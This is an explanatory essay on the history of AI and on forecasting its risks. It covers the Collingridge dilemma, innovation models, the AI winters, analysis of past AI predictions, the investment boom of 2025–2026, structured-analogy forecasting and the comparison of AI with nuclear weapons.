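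David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change. The millennium bug is an example of the second half of this problem. In the 1960s programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, and four decades later organisations that had no part in that choice had to pay for repairs. The Royal Society review recommends regulating before harm happens, by making companies show that their AI meets requirements for security, accuracy and non-discrimination before they deploy it.

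A middle course is to regulate AI's effects, as Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* proposes. A law against fraud or discrimination applies whether the offender uses a language model or a telephone, so legislators don't need to know which stage AI has reached. This works less well for harms that can't be undone.

Anyone who does wait needs to decide in advance what would end the wait, which can be done without a theory of stages. Miikkulainen and colleagues give no test for "absolutely necessary", but Makrehchi suggests checking whether audits, deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave, and incident reports reliably reduce harm. If harm grows faster than oversight can handle, the existing approach has failed. A new capability can also serve as the trigger, as Ball's own position shows. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 but supported its successor,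 SB 53, in 2025 because new "reasoning" models had impressed him.

The four stages described by Miikkulainen and colleagues hold up fairly well as a checklist of problems to look for at any time, even if they are not a law of history. They gave someone planning AI policy in 2019 a reasonable starting point, because the four dangers listed were all real. AI companies built incompatible products, people made false images and recordings with AI, and a few large firms control much of the computing power. MIT Sloan describes researchers who worry that dominant AI platforms could stifle innovation, although they also note that standard interfaces to popular language models make it easier for developers to change supplier.

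Anyone who defends the account by treating the stages as a checklist has to give up Miikkulainen and colleagues' claim that AI will become powerful enough to run much of society's infrastructure "only" by going through these phases. Three of the recommendations don't depend on that claim, since setting standards, protecting competition and choosing objectives make sense in any order. The advice to delay regulation is harder to justify without it, because it is advice about timing.

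### The linear model of innovation

The four stages begin when companies start to sell the results of research. The linear model of innovation, which is older and more general, also covers what comes before that. In this model, basic research leads to applied research, then to products, then to widespread use.

People often trace the model to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed US military research during the Second World War. In his 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, he called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and argued that the government should fund it because industry would not fund enough of it. Congress created the National Science Foundation five years later.

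The linear model would make forecasting easier if it held, because dangerous capabilities would appear in scientific papers years before anyone could buy them, and everyone would be warned before any harm occurred. The atomic bomb roughly fits the model, since it followed from a published discovery in physics.

The engineer Stephen Kline and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg rejected this picture in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). In their alternative, the chain-linked model, the central chain starts with a possible market rather than research. It then moves through invention or a first design, detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and finally sales. Feedback loops run back from every step to earlier ones. For example, when customers complain, engineers change the design, or the company may discover that it has been making the wrong product.

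In the chain-linked model, research can happen alongside any step. Designers who meet a problem first use existing knowledge and need new research only if that fails. New products also help scientists by giving them something to explain. Engineers were building steam engines long before physicists worked out thermodynamics. Kline and Rosenberg accepted that new science sometimes leads directly to an invention, but thought this was uncommon.

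The transistor partly fits both models. Its inventors at Bell Labs relied on recent physics and wanted to replace the vacuum tubes in communications networks, which looks linear. But its first commercial market was hearing aids, according to Fortune (2025). The tubes in hearing aids got hot, burned out and needed a battery pack worn on the belt. A hearing aid was also simple enough to redesign around a transistor, while networks took decades to change over. Sales of hearing aids then helped to pay for better transistors. A forecaster who watched only telephone exchanges would have thought the transistor was making little progress.

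The historian David Edgerton argued in *"The Linear Model" Did Not Exist* (2004) that hardly anyone had ever held the linear model, and that academics had built it up as something to attack. Bush made the narrower claim that basic research deserved public money. Governments and companies spent far more on development than on basic research, which they would have been unlikely to do if they thought that discoveries turned into products more or less by themselves.

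Edgerton is probably right that policymakers did not believe in the linear model, at least in the simple form that critics describe. Criticism of the model can still help forecasters, because people can reason linearly without holding any theory of innovation. They do so when they expect AI risks to appear first in research papers, then in products and only later in society. ChatGPT did not follow that order. OpenAI released it partly to learn from how people used it, so public use came before some of the research on its weaknesses.

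### Speech recognition and an antitrust case

Accidents outside a field can matter as much as feedback within it. In the 1970s most researchers who wanted computers to recognise speech tried to write down what a human listener knows about language. A group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek used statistics instead. Given a recording A, their system looked for the sequence of words W that maximised

P(W) × P(A | W)

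The first factor is the probability that someone would say those words, and the second is the probability that saying them would produce that sound. The group estimated the first by counting how often sequences of words appear in a large body of text. For example, they estimated the chance that "York" follows "in New" by dividing the number of times "in New York" appears by the number of times "in New" appears.

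This takes an enormous amount of text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but a system built from little text will also lack many that people use. Very little text existed in digital form at the time.

IBM happened to have a large body of digitized text because of a federal antitrust case against it that lasted from 1969 to 1982. For the case, IBM had a warehouse full of keypunch operators type more than 100,000 pages of witness testimony onto punched cards. The historian Xiaochang Li, who interviewed members of the speech group, tells the story in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The researchers reused the testimony as a training set of about 100 million words. These round numbers don't fit together very well, since they imply about a thousand words a page, which is a lot for typed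 testimony. The researchers also had access to more computing power than anyone else.

The method spread from speech to other language tasks, and then to machine vision and bioinformatics. Today's language models still predict words from earlier words, although they use neural networks instead of counts. Li concludes that the rise of data-driven AI was "neither natural nor inevitable".

Economists call this kind of history path dependence, which means that the outcome depends on earlier, often accidental, events that closed off alternatives. In a simple example, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the first three draws are all red, there is a 94% chance that red will end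 up with the majority, although neither colour had an advantage at the start. The economist Brian Arthur used models like this for competing technologies, where each new user attracts more users because there will be more software, spare parts and trained people.

Nobody can forecast the winner before the first draw, even with perfect knowledge of the rules. After a few draws the forecast gets much easier, but the result also gets harder to change, so forecasters face Collingridge's problem too.

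It is less clear that AI's turn to data was like the urn. The antitrust testimony gave IBM's researchers a head start, but other groups would have had plenty of digital text by the 1990s, when the web began to grow. The same approach won in several other fields, each with its own data, which suggests that it had real advantages. The lawsuit may mainly have made the turn to data happen sooner.

Either way, the accident affected which risks people should have expected. A program with hand-written rules fails where a rule is missing or wrong, and an expert can often find that rule by reading the program. A system trained on text picks up the biases in the text, and nobody can point to a line of code that contains them. Li argues that bias and misinformation come from the data-driven method itself, because such a system predicts likely outputs without any account of what it is modelling. That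 goes a bit far, since people can write biased rules too. But a forecaster in 1970 who considered the dangers of AI carefully would have had a different kind of machine in mind. Knowing every paper in the field wouldn't have helped much, because the missing training text was in IBM's legal files.

### Chips built for games

The accident took much longer to come for neural networks. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, traces their mathematical logic to the 1940s. For decades they usually performed worse than other methods, partly because ordinary processors were too slow to train large networks.

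The solution came from chips designed for video games. To draw a moving scene, a computer has to work out the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. The calculations for different pixels are nearly identical and mostly independent, so chip makers designed graphics processors that did huge numbers of them at once. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which also splits into many small identical calculations. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to program its graphics processors for other purposes.

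Graphics chips greatly reduced the hardware needed to train large neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion adjustable connections. A year later, a Stanford-led team trained one of the same size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics chips. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-labelling contest, ran on two graphics cards that anyone could buy for a gaming PC.

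Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can beat a better one because it suits the hardware and software available at the time. When an approach fails, researchers often can't tell whether the idea was bad or the hardware didn't suit it. By the 1990s many researchers had given up on neural networks, which was reasonable given the computers they had.

An old failure is therefore weak evidence that a method will never be dangerous. An idea may sit unused for thirty years and then improve very quickly when suitable hardware arrives, because much of the theory already exists. In the 2000s, the useful warning signs were in the computer game market, where millions of players were paying for faster chips every year, but few of the people who worried about AI were looking there.

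The hardware lottery is now less random because AI brings in enough money for companies to design chips specially for it. This creates the kind of feedback loop Kline and Rosenberg described. Because the chips suit neural networks, researchers use neural networks, and companies then build more chips for them. The loop also makes the next few years somewhat easier to forecast, as long as no rival method does well on different hardware.

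Governments now rely on this dependence too. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the controls to one of Nvidia's top gaming cards. Such controls can slow the development of dangerous systems only while those systems need chips that few companies can make. If a method worked as well on ordinary processors, the controls would be much less effective, and a forecast based only on the number of advanced chips would not reflect the change.

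## The AI winters and forecasts of another

Neural networks went without suitable hardware for decades, and AI research as a whole has lost its funding and reputation more than once. People usually count two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in 1987. Funding stopped for different reasons each time, and those reasons matter to anyone who expects the present boom to end the same way.

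### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first big funding cut came before either winter. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. The US government wanted to read Soviet science and paid for a decade of research into machine translation. In October 1963, it asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and by April 1964 the Academy had set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC).

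Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the committee treated translation as a service to be bought as cheaply as possible. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the output, while outside translators could deliver one in as little as 65. Readers needed about twice as long to read uncorrected machine output as a human translation, so the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It also found no shortage of translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

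The committee's 1966 report put government spending over the previous ten years at about $20 million. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer for translation research in the United States, because the total included other language research and probably a lot of computer equipment. He agrees that the translations were poor, but faults the committee for considering only what the US government needed from Russian. He also thinks it was unfair to compare systems meant for any text with the 1954 demonstration.

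Large-scale American funding stopped for about twenty years. A project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. Georgetown's project had lost its funding in 1963, before the committee existed, but two laboratories had its system installed and working.

The National Academy of Sciences wanted some research on computers and language to continue. Its report *Language and Machines* (1966) opens with a letter proposing $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, because reviewers feared that the report alone would end support for that field too.

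### The Lighthill report

AI researchers had made much larger promises than machine translation researchers. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every job in an organisation.

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review artificial intelligence, a field new to him. He spent two months on the survey, which the council published with replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He found the work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain respectable but disappointing, and he saw little reason to fund general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two.

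Lighthill blamed many of AI's failures on the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program has to choose among ten actions at every step. Looking six steps ahead means checking a million sequences, and looking twelve steps ahead means checking a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster would let the program look only three steps further. McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that AI researchers had known about this problem from the beginning.

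In 1972, scientists were still writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. They were wrong, but Lighthill was also wrong about several things. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By the late 1990s, American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Frederick Jelinek joined IBM the year Lighthill finished his survey, and his statistical methods later transformed speech recognition.

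An overview published with the report says the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI in Britain that lasted almost a decade. The recovery began with a 1982 meeting that led to AI's share of the Alvey programme, a £350 million government effort covering several kinds of computing.

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. If so, the report was both a cause and partly a result of the funders' loss of confidence. Haigh also doubts that it did much damage abroad. ARPA, the US military's research agency, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. Those laboratories would have suffered when Congress restricted ARPA to work with a direct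 military purpose, whatever Lighthill wrote.

Meanwhile the field kept growing. The AI interest group of the main American computing society had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and researchers could easily stay members after losing a grant, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. The 1970s look more like a bad decade for British AI research and a few famous American laboratories.

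### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Haigh does accept the second winter. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the 1980s boom a government-funded bubble. Japan set aside $850 million in 1981 for computers that would converse, translate and reason. The US military responded with a programme that had spent $100 million by 1985. Companies spent over a billion dollars, mostly on expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from human specialists. The best known, XCON, checked customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Estimates of its savings range from $40 million over six years to $25 million a year.

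Many developers wrote these systems in the programming language Lisp and ran them on expensive computers designed for it. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year because ordinary workstations from Sun and others could run the same programs more cheaply. This was a failure of the hardware business, and customers could have kept their expert systems by running them on workstations.

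But the systems also made absurd mistakes on unusual cases, and each new rule made the rest harder to maintain. According to the online history *A History of AI*, XCON eventually needed 59 technical staff. Jack Schwartz, the new head of the US military's computing office, decided that AI wasn't the next big thing and cut funding for it sharply.

Some of the work survived under other names. Eve Phillips titled her MIT thesis on 1980s AI companies *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999). A military planning program from the same period did so well in the 1991 Gulf War that it reportedly repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI. Funders withdrew just as neural networks, the approach behind today's systems, were starting to work. A 1986 paper popularised backpropagation, the method researchers still use to train them, and in 1989 a team at Bell Labs used it to read handwritten postcodes.

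### Twenty years away

People often say that human-level AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 included a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. About a third (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The paper found little support for another popular theory, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

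Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, with 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts in the 16-to-25-year range. This widely repeated result came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert made it. Ray Kurzweil and several others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

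Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Researchers working specifically on human-level AI placed it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The clustering therefore remains, but the claim that experts' predictions are just like everyone else's does not hold. These groups are small, and people who publish a date may be more optimistic than their colleagues. Most of the computer scientists Michie surveyed in the early 1970s seem to have thought that human-level AI would take more than forty years, but the database counts the whole survey as one prediction.

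Fifteen of the dated predictions had already failed by 2012. To see what this implies, suppose that forecasters always predict human-level AI in twenty years, and that it arrives in 2040. Every forecast made before 2020 is too early, the one made in 2020 is right, and later ones are too late. If it arrives in 2100 instead, every forecast made before 2080 is too early. In both cases, someone looking back from 2026 sees that every forecast that has come due has failed. The failures rule out an early arrival, but we can't use them to tell whether the right date is 2040 or 2100.

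Past forecasts give us a reason to distrust intuition about when AI will arrive. If people's intuitive answer is "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000, it contains very little information about AI. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts generally judge badly when they get no feedback, and someone who forecasts twenty years ahead gets none for twenty years. They recommend being much more uncertain about dates, and so taking both earlier and later arrivals more seriously.

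### It happened twice, so it will happen again

The simplest argument for another winter is that both earlier booms ended in one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, the chance that an outcome seen s times in n cases will occur in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Two winters after two booms gives a 75% chance that the current boom will also end in one, or 50% if Haigh is right that the first boom led to no real winter. We could also count years instead. Two winters in the seventy years since the field got its name implies about a 25% chance that another will start in any given decade.

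These figures differ by a factor of three because they use different reference classes, and two cases are too few to show which class is best. The formula also assumes that the present boom shares whatever caused the earlier ones to end.

Actual forecasts of a winter have a mixed record. At a conference in 1984, the AI researchers Roger Schank and Drew McDermott warned that enthusiasm had got out of hand. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years the start-ups had failed and everyone had renamed their research projects. He offered this as a worst case, but much of it came true from 1987. Later warnings have done worse:

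| Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filip Piekniewski, a machine-vision researcher, May 2018: an AI winter is "well on its way" | Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and the car start-up Argo AI closed in 2022, but investment in AI as a whole grew enormously |
| Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, January 2024: another winter may be just around the corner | None so far; spending on data centres has risen sharply every year |

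Piekniewski was partly right, because he singled out self-driving cars as overhyped. He also compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen eventually but impossible to date. That may be true, but nobody can prove such a forecast wrong, just as nobody can disprove a forecast that something is "twenty years away".

### The old conditions in 2026

It is more useful to ask whether whatever ended the earlier booms is present now.

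| Before the earlier cuts | In 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Results fell far short of promises | Measured abilities have risen quickly, though the promises have grown too |
| Few products earned money | The leading AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year |
| A few government agencies paid for most of the research | A few companies pay for most of the computing |
| Cheaper machines undercut specialised hardware | Nvidia's chips still sell, but cheap and free models put pressure on prices |
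| Hand-written rules became too expensive to maintain | Models learn from data, but are expensive to train and run |

Revenue is the clearest difference between today's AI companies and those of the 1980s. OpenAI's annualised revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026). In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), but an August estimate was only a little over $40 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Even if these figures are somewhat too high, no AI company of the 1980s earned anything comparable.

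AI research still depends on a few funders. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The $20 million in the ALPAC report would be about $200 million in today's money, which these four companies now spend in roughly two and a half hours. If their shareholders lost patience, research could lose far more money than Schwartz cut.

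### The case for a bust and the case against

The argument for a bust starts with the size of these investments. Spread over five years, the spending of 2025 and 2026 comes to about $227 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff. The reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to at most $135 billion a year, and both pay much of that to the companies that own the data centres. The comparison is rough because buildings last longer than five years, some of the investment has nothing to do with AI, and the four companies have other AI customers. But it suggests that the investment makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Many customers have yet to see a return. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit.

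Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Telephone equipment makers similarly lent money to their customers in the late 1990s, and lost much of it when the dot-com boom ended. The Nasdaq share index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

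During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, railway investment reached about 7% of national income, and railway shares then lost more than half their value. The four companies plan to invest a little over 2% of US national income in 2026, so the AI boom is smaller on this measure, although many other companies are investing too.

On the other hand, most dot-com companies had little revenue, whereas today's biggest investors are very profitable and pay for most of their data centres out of earnings, though they have begun to borrow more. OpenAI's revenue has at least tripled every year, if the latest report is right, and one more year like that would remove most of the gap. Cheaper competition hasn't caused a collapse either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive model in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, perhaps because investors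 expected a repeat of the Lisp machine collapse. But demand for Nvidia's chips kept rising, presumably because cheaper AI led people to use more of it.

A bust looks quite possible, and a slowdown in growth alone could cause it. It would also leave less behind than the earlier manias did, because AI chips are out of date within several years. Britain kept its railway lines, and internet companies later used fibre-optic cables that bankrupt firms had laid.

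### A bust is different from a halt

Investors can lose a fortune while a technology keeps improving and spreading. The number of people online more than doubled between 2000 and 2005. Research on neural networks continued through the winter that began in 1987. But a commercial bust also affects research funding and the choice of research topics, as Senator argues in *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert-systems boom with the present one. This effect is probably stronger today, because the most capable systems need far more computing than a university can afford.

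A financial bust would reduce some risks. Companies would train fewer very large models, and those with no money to race their rivals would have less reason to release systems before testing them properly. Governments would have more time to prepare. But a company close to bankruptcy may cut safety research first, because it brings in no revenue. Failed firms would sell their chips cheaply, including to people they would once have refused to serve. A few survivors could control the industry, and banks and pension funds would lose money regardless of what AI can do.

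A halt in capability growth would mainly reduce the risks from systems more powerful than today's, such as AI that people can't control. Criminals could still use existing models, including those anyone can download, and employers could keep replacing staff with them for years. But defenders would face a threat that had stopped growing, and could gradually catch up.

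## An experiment on forecasting by analogy, and the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons

Anyone who expects a third AI winter because there have been two is forecasting by analogy. People usually do this without any procedure, and often stop at the first past case that supports what they already think. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on Milford Haven, a Welsh port that it considered the most similar site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

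Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use this story to explain why forecasters need a stricter method, such as their own structured analogies. A journal published the work in 2007. They also describe a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was designing a school curriculum and expected to prepare its proposal in 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman asked a member who had seen many such projects to think about them, he said that about 40% of the teams had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The member had known how the other teams fared all along but hadn't used that knowledge in his own estimate.

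### From past cases to a forecast

In a structured analogy, an administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, lists the possible outcomes, and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as possible, without yet judging how similar they are. For each case, the expert then notes the similarities and differences, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the listed outcome closest to what happened.

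The administrator, not the expert, then derives the forecast using a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast. For example, one expert considering a hostile takeover bid listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The outcome of the bank takeover matched "succeeded at, or close to" the offer price, so that became the forecast.

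### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that experts wouldn't recognise them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes. The table gives the share of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
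| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
| Sports players' pay demand | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
| Two countries' dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
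| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

Unaided experts did little better than guessing. Experts who used structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but more than half of their forecasts were still wrong. Most of the improvement came from the conflicts over the sports players and the dam. If those two were excluded, an average of 36% of forecasts would have been correct with analogies and 31% without.

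The two groups may also have differed in how much they knew about such conflicts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts at random, and 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts came from people who had tried to think of similar cases and failed. Everyone in the other group had thought of at least one. Comparing forecasts from the same experts avoids this problem. In 22 cases, an expert's personal forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45% of the time. This is better evidence for the rule, though 22 cases are not many.

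Experts who thought of only one case were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who thought of two or more. Experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one did best, at 60%. That figure comes from 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict, so one different result would change it by roughly four percentage points.

Discussing the conflicts didn't help. Experts who worked alone were right 44% of the time (75 forecasts) and those who collaborated 42% (22 forecasts), although the collaborators had far more experience of managing conflicts. General experience seems to have helped little. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007) describes a companion study of the same conflicts in which undergraduates were right 29% of the time. Unaided experts with at least five years' experience were also right 29% of the time, and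 those with less experience 36%.

### Why technology is harder

The conflicts suited the method in ways that technology often doesn't. Strikes and takeovers happen every year, so many experts had been through something similar. The parties had a few options, and the experts didn't have to predict when the parties would choose one. Someone forecasting when AI will cause a particular harm has to predict a date, and may have few earlier cases to draw on and no expert with direct experience of the closest one.

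Technology also changes between the old case and the new one. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, used American sales of 23 older products, such as fax machines and video recorders, to forecast yearly sales of 21 newer ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They used the Bass model, in which

new buyers this year = (p + q × Y/m) × (m − Y)

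Here Y is the number of people who have already bought the product, and m is the number who eventually will. The parameter p measures the tendency to buy without influence from others, and q measures the influence of earlier buyers. Goodwin and colleagues took p and q from the older products. They estimated m from the new product's actual sales, which a real forecaster could not have known.

Even with this advantage, forecasts that combined several older products missed by about half of a product's average yearly sales. Forecasts based only on the most similar product, judged on 13 characteristics, missed by 65%. Those based on a product picked at random missed by 69%, and the difference could easily be chance. In the conflict test, by contrast, forecasts based on the highest-rated case had done better than those from four ways of combining cases.

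One reason for the large errors was that q had risen, so new products were catching on faster. A method that estimated q from the older products was 0.26 too low on average. If p is 0.02, raising q from 0.40 to 0.66 moves peak sales from about seven years after launch to about five. Adding more old products would not have corrected the underestimate, because they all came from the slower period.

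*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested a looser version of the method on two technology policies in a European Union country, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that taught parents about internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement. Another twenty recalled similar cases and then made their own forecasts, without a rule for deriving them from those cases. Analogies reduced the average error from 95% to 87%, but the whole improvement came from one of the five questions, which asked how many weeks it would take for half the students to join. On the other four, the average error rose from 65% to 72%.

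A group of five experts who pooled their analogies in a restaurant did much better, with an average error of 43%. This contradicts the finding that collaboration doesn't help, but it was only one group, and Nikolopoulos and colleagues had rated all five members as highly expert. The group was still off by two and a half weeks on the laptop question, where the right answer was three and a half weeks. Practice may also help. Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *Superforecasting reality check*, report that extra training in structured analogies improved forecasts.

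There is little evidence for using structured analogies to forecast technology. The method probably works better than picking one convenient analogy, but we shouldn't expect its forecasts about AI to be right 60% of the time.

### An invented forecast of an AI law

Suppose someone wants to forecast how long after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 the United States will take to pass a general law against one of the main harms of AI. The possible outcomes are within 7 years (by late 2029), in 7 to 15 years (by late 2037), or later. The example and its similarity ratings are invented. The laws are real, but the starting dates are rough.

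| Past case | Start | General federal law | Time taken | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computerised credit records | about 1965 | Fair Credit Reporting Act, 1970 | about 5 years | 5 |
| Commercial email | about 1994 | CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | about 9 years | 4 |
| Social networks | about 2004 | None in the first 20 years | more than 20 years | 7 |

Social networks have the highest rating, so the rule predicts a law after late 2037. If the expert hadn't thought of social networks, credit records would have had the highest rating and the rule would have predicted a law by late 2029. Dropping either of the other cases wouldn't change the forecast.

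The forecast also depends on the ratings, which look precise but reflect an expert's beliefs about what makes Congress act. One expert might rate social networks highly because big companies offered them free to the public and people disagreed about the harm. Another might give credit records an 8 because they expect AI to be used to refuse people loans and jobs, which is much closer to the problem with those records. The forecast would then again be a law by late 2029.

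Weighting the cases in proportion to their ratings makes the forecast less sensitive. It gives a 31% chance of a law within 7 years, 25% for 7 to 15 years and 44% for later. Without social networks, the first two figures rise to 56% and 44% and the chance of a longer wait falls to zero, but two cases are too few to rule out a longer wait.

The starting dates are also a problem. In 1978, a computer salesman sent an advertisement to several hundred people on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Counting from then, the email law took 25 years instead of nine. The administrator also has to decide what counts as a general law. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In the example, the act is considered too narrow to count, but if it were counted, the AI law would have taken less than three years.

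### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The best-known analogy for the dangers of AI is nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI. They cover four problems: how to handle a powerful technology in its early years, how rival countries can avoid disaster, what international bodies and treaties to create, and how to regulate safety within a country.

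Some proposals would create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Others would restrict advanced chips as governments restrict uranium, or make AI companies carry insurance as nuclear operators do. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" adapts the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. In this version, each country avoids rushing to build superior AI because its rivals could sabotage the machines.

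Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the review shows how researchers use the comparison, but not how many think it worthless. Some of the 43 works also consider aviation or biotechnology, but they all draw on the same nuclear history, so they should not be counted as 43 separate cases.

Using this history as a structured analogy produces very different forecasts. Suppose the question is how long it will take to create an international body that inspects AI. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation, but negotiations had failed by the end of the year. The IAEA began work in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima. The treaty that now obliges most countries to accept its inspections opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Counting the same intervals from ChatGPT's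 release in 2022 gives 2034 or 2045, but an attempt could also fail within months, as the Baruch Plan did.

Researchers who make this comparison admit many differences. AI is useful across the whole economy, private companies develop most of it, and software is much harder to inspect than a nuclear plant. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) adds that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage to a country that can already retaliate after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop being worth having.

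### One history, with gaps

The nuclear age happened only once, which would be a problem for the analogy even if AI closely resembled nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe say that one large shock could have led to a different outcome, so they advise readers to focus more on how people formed beliefs and made decisions than on how the episode ended. They also think that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. These two views are hard to reconcile, since a failure with that many causes should have happened despite most shocks.

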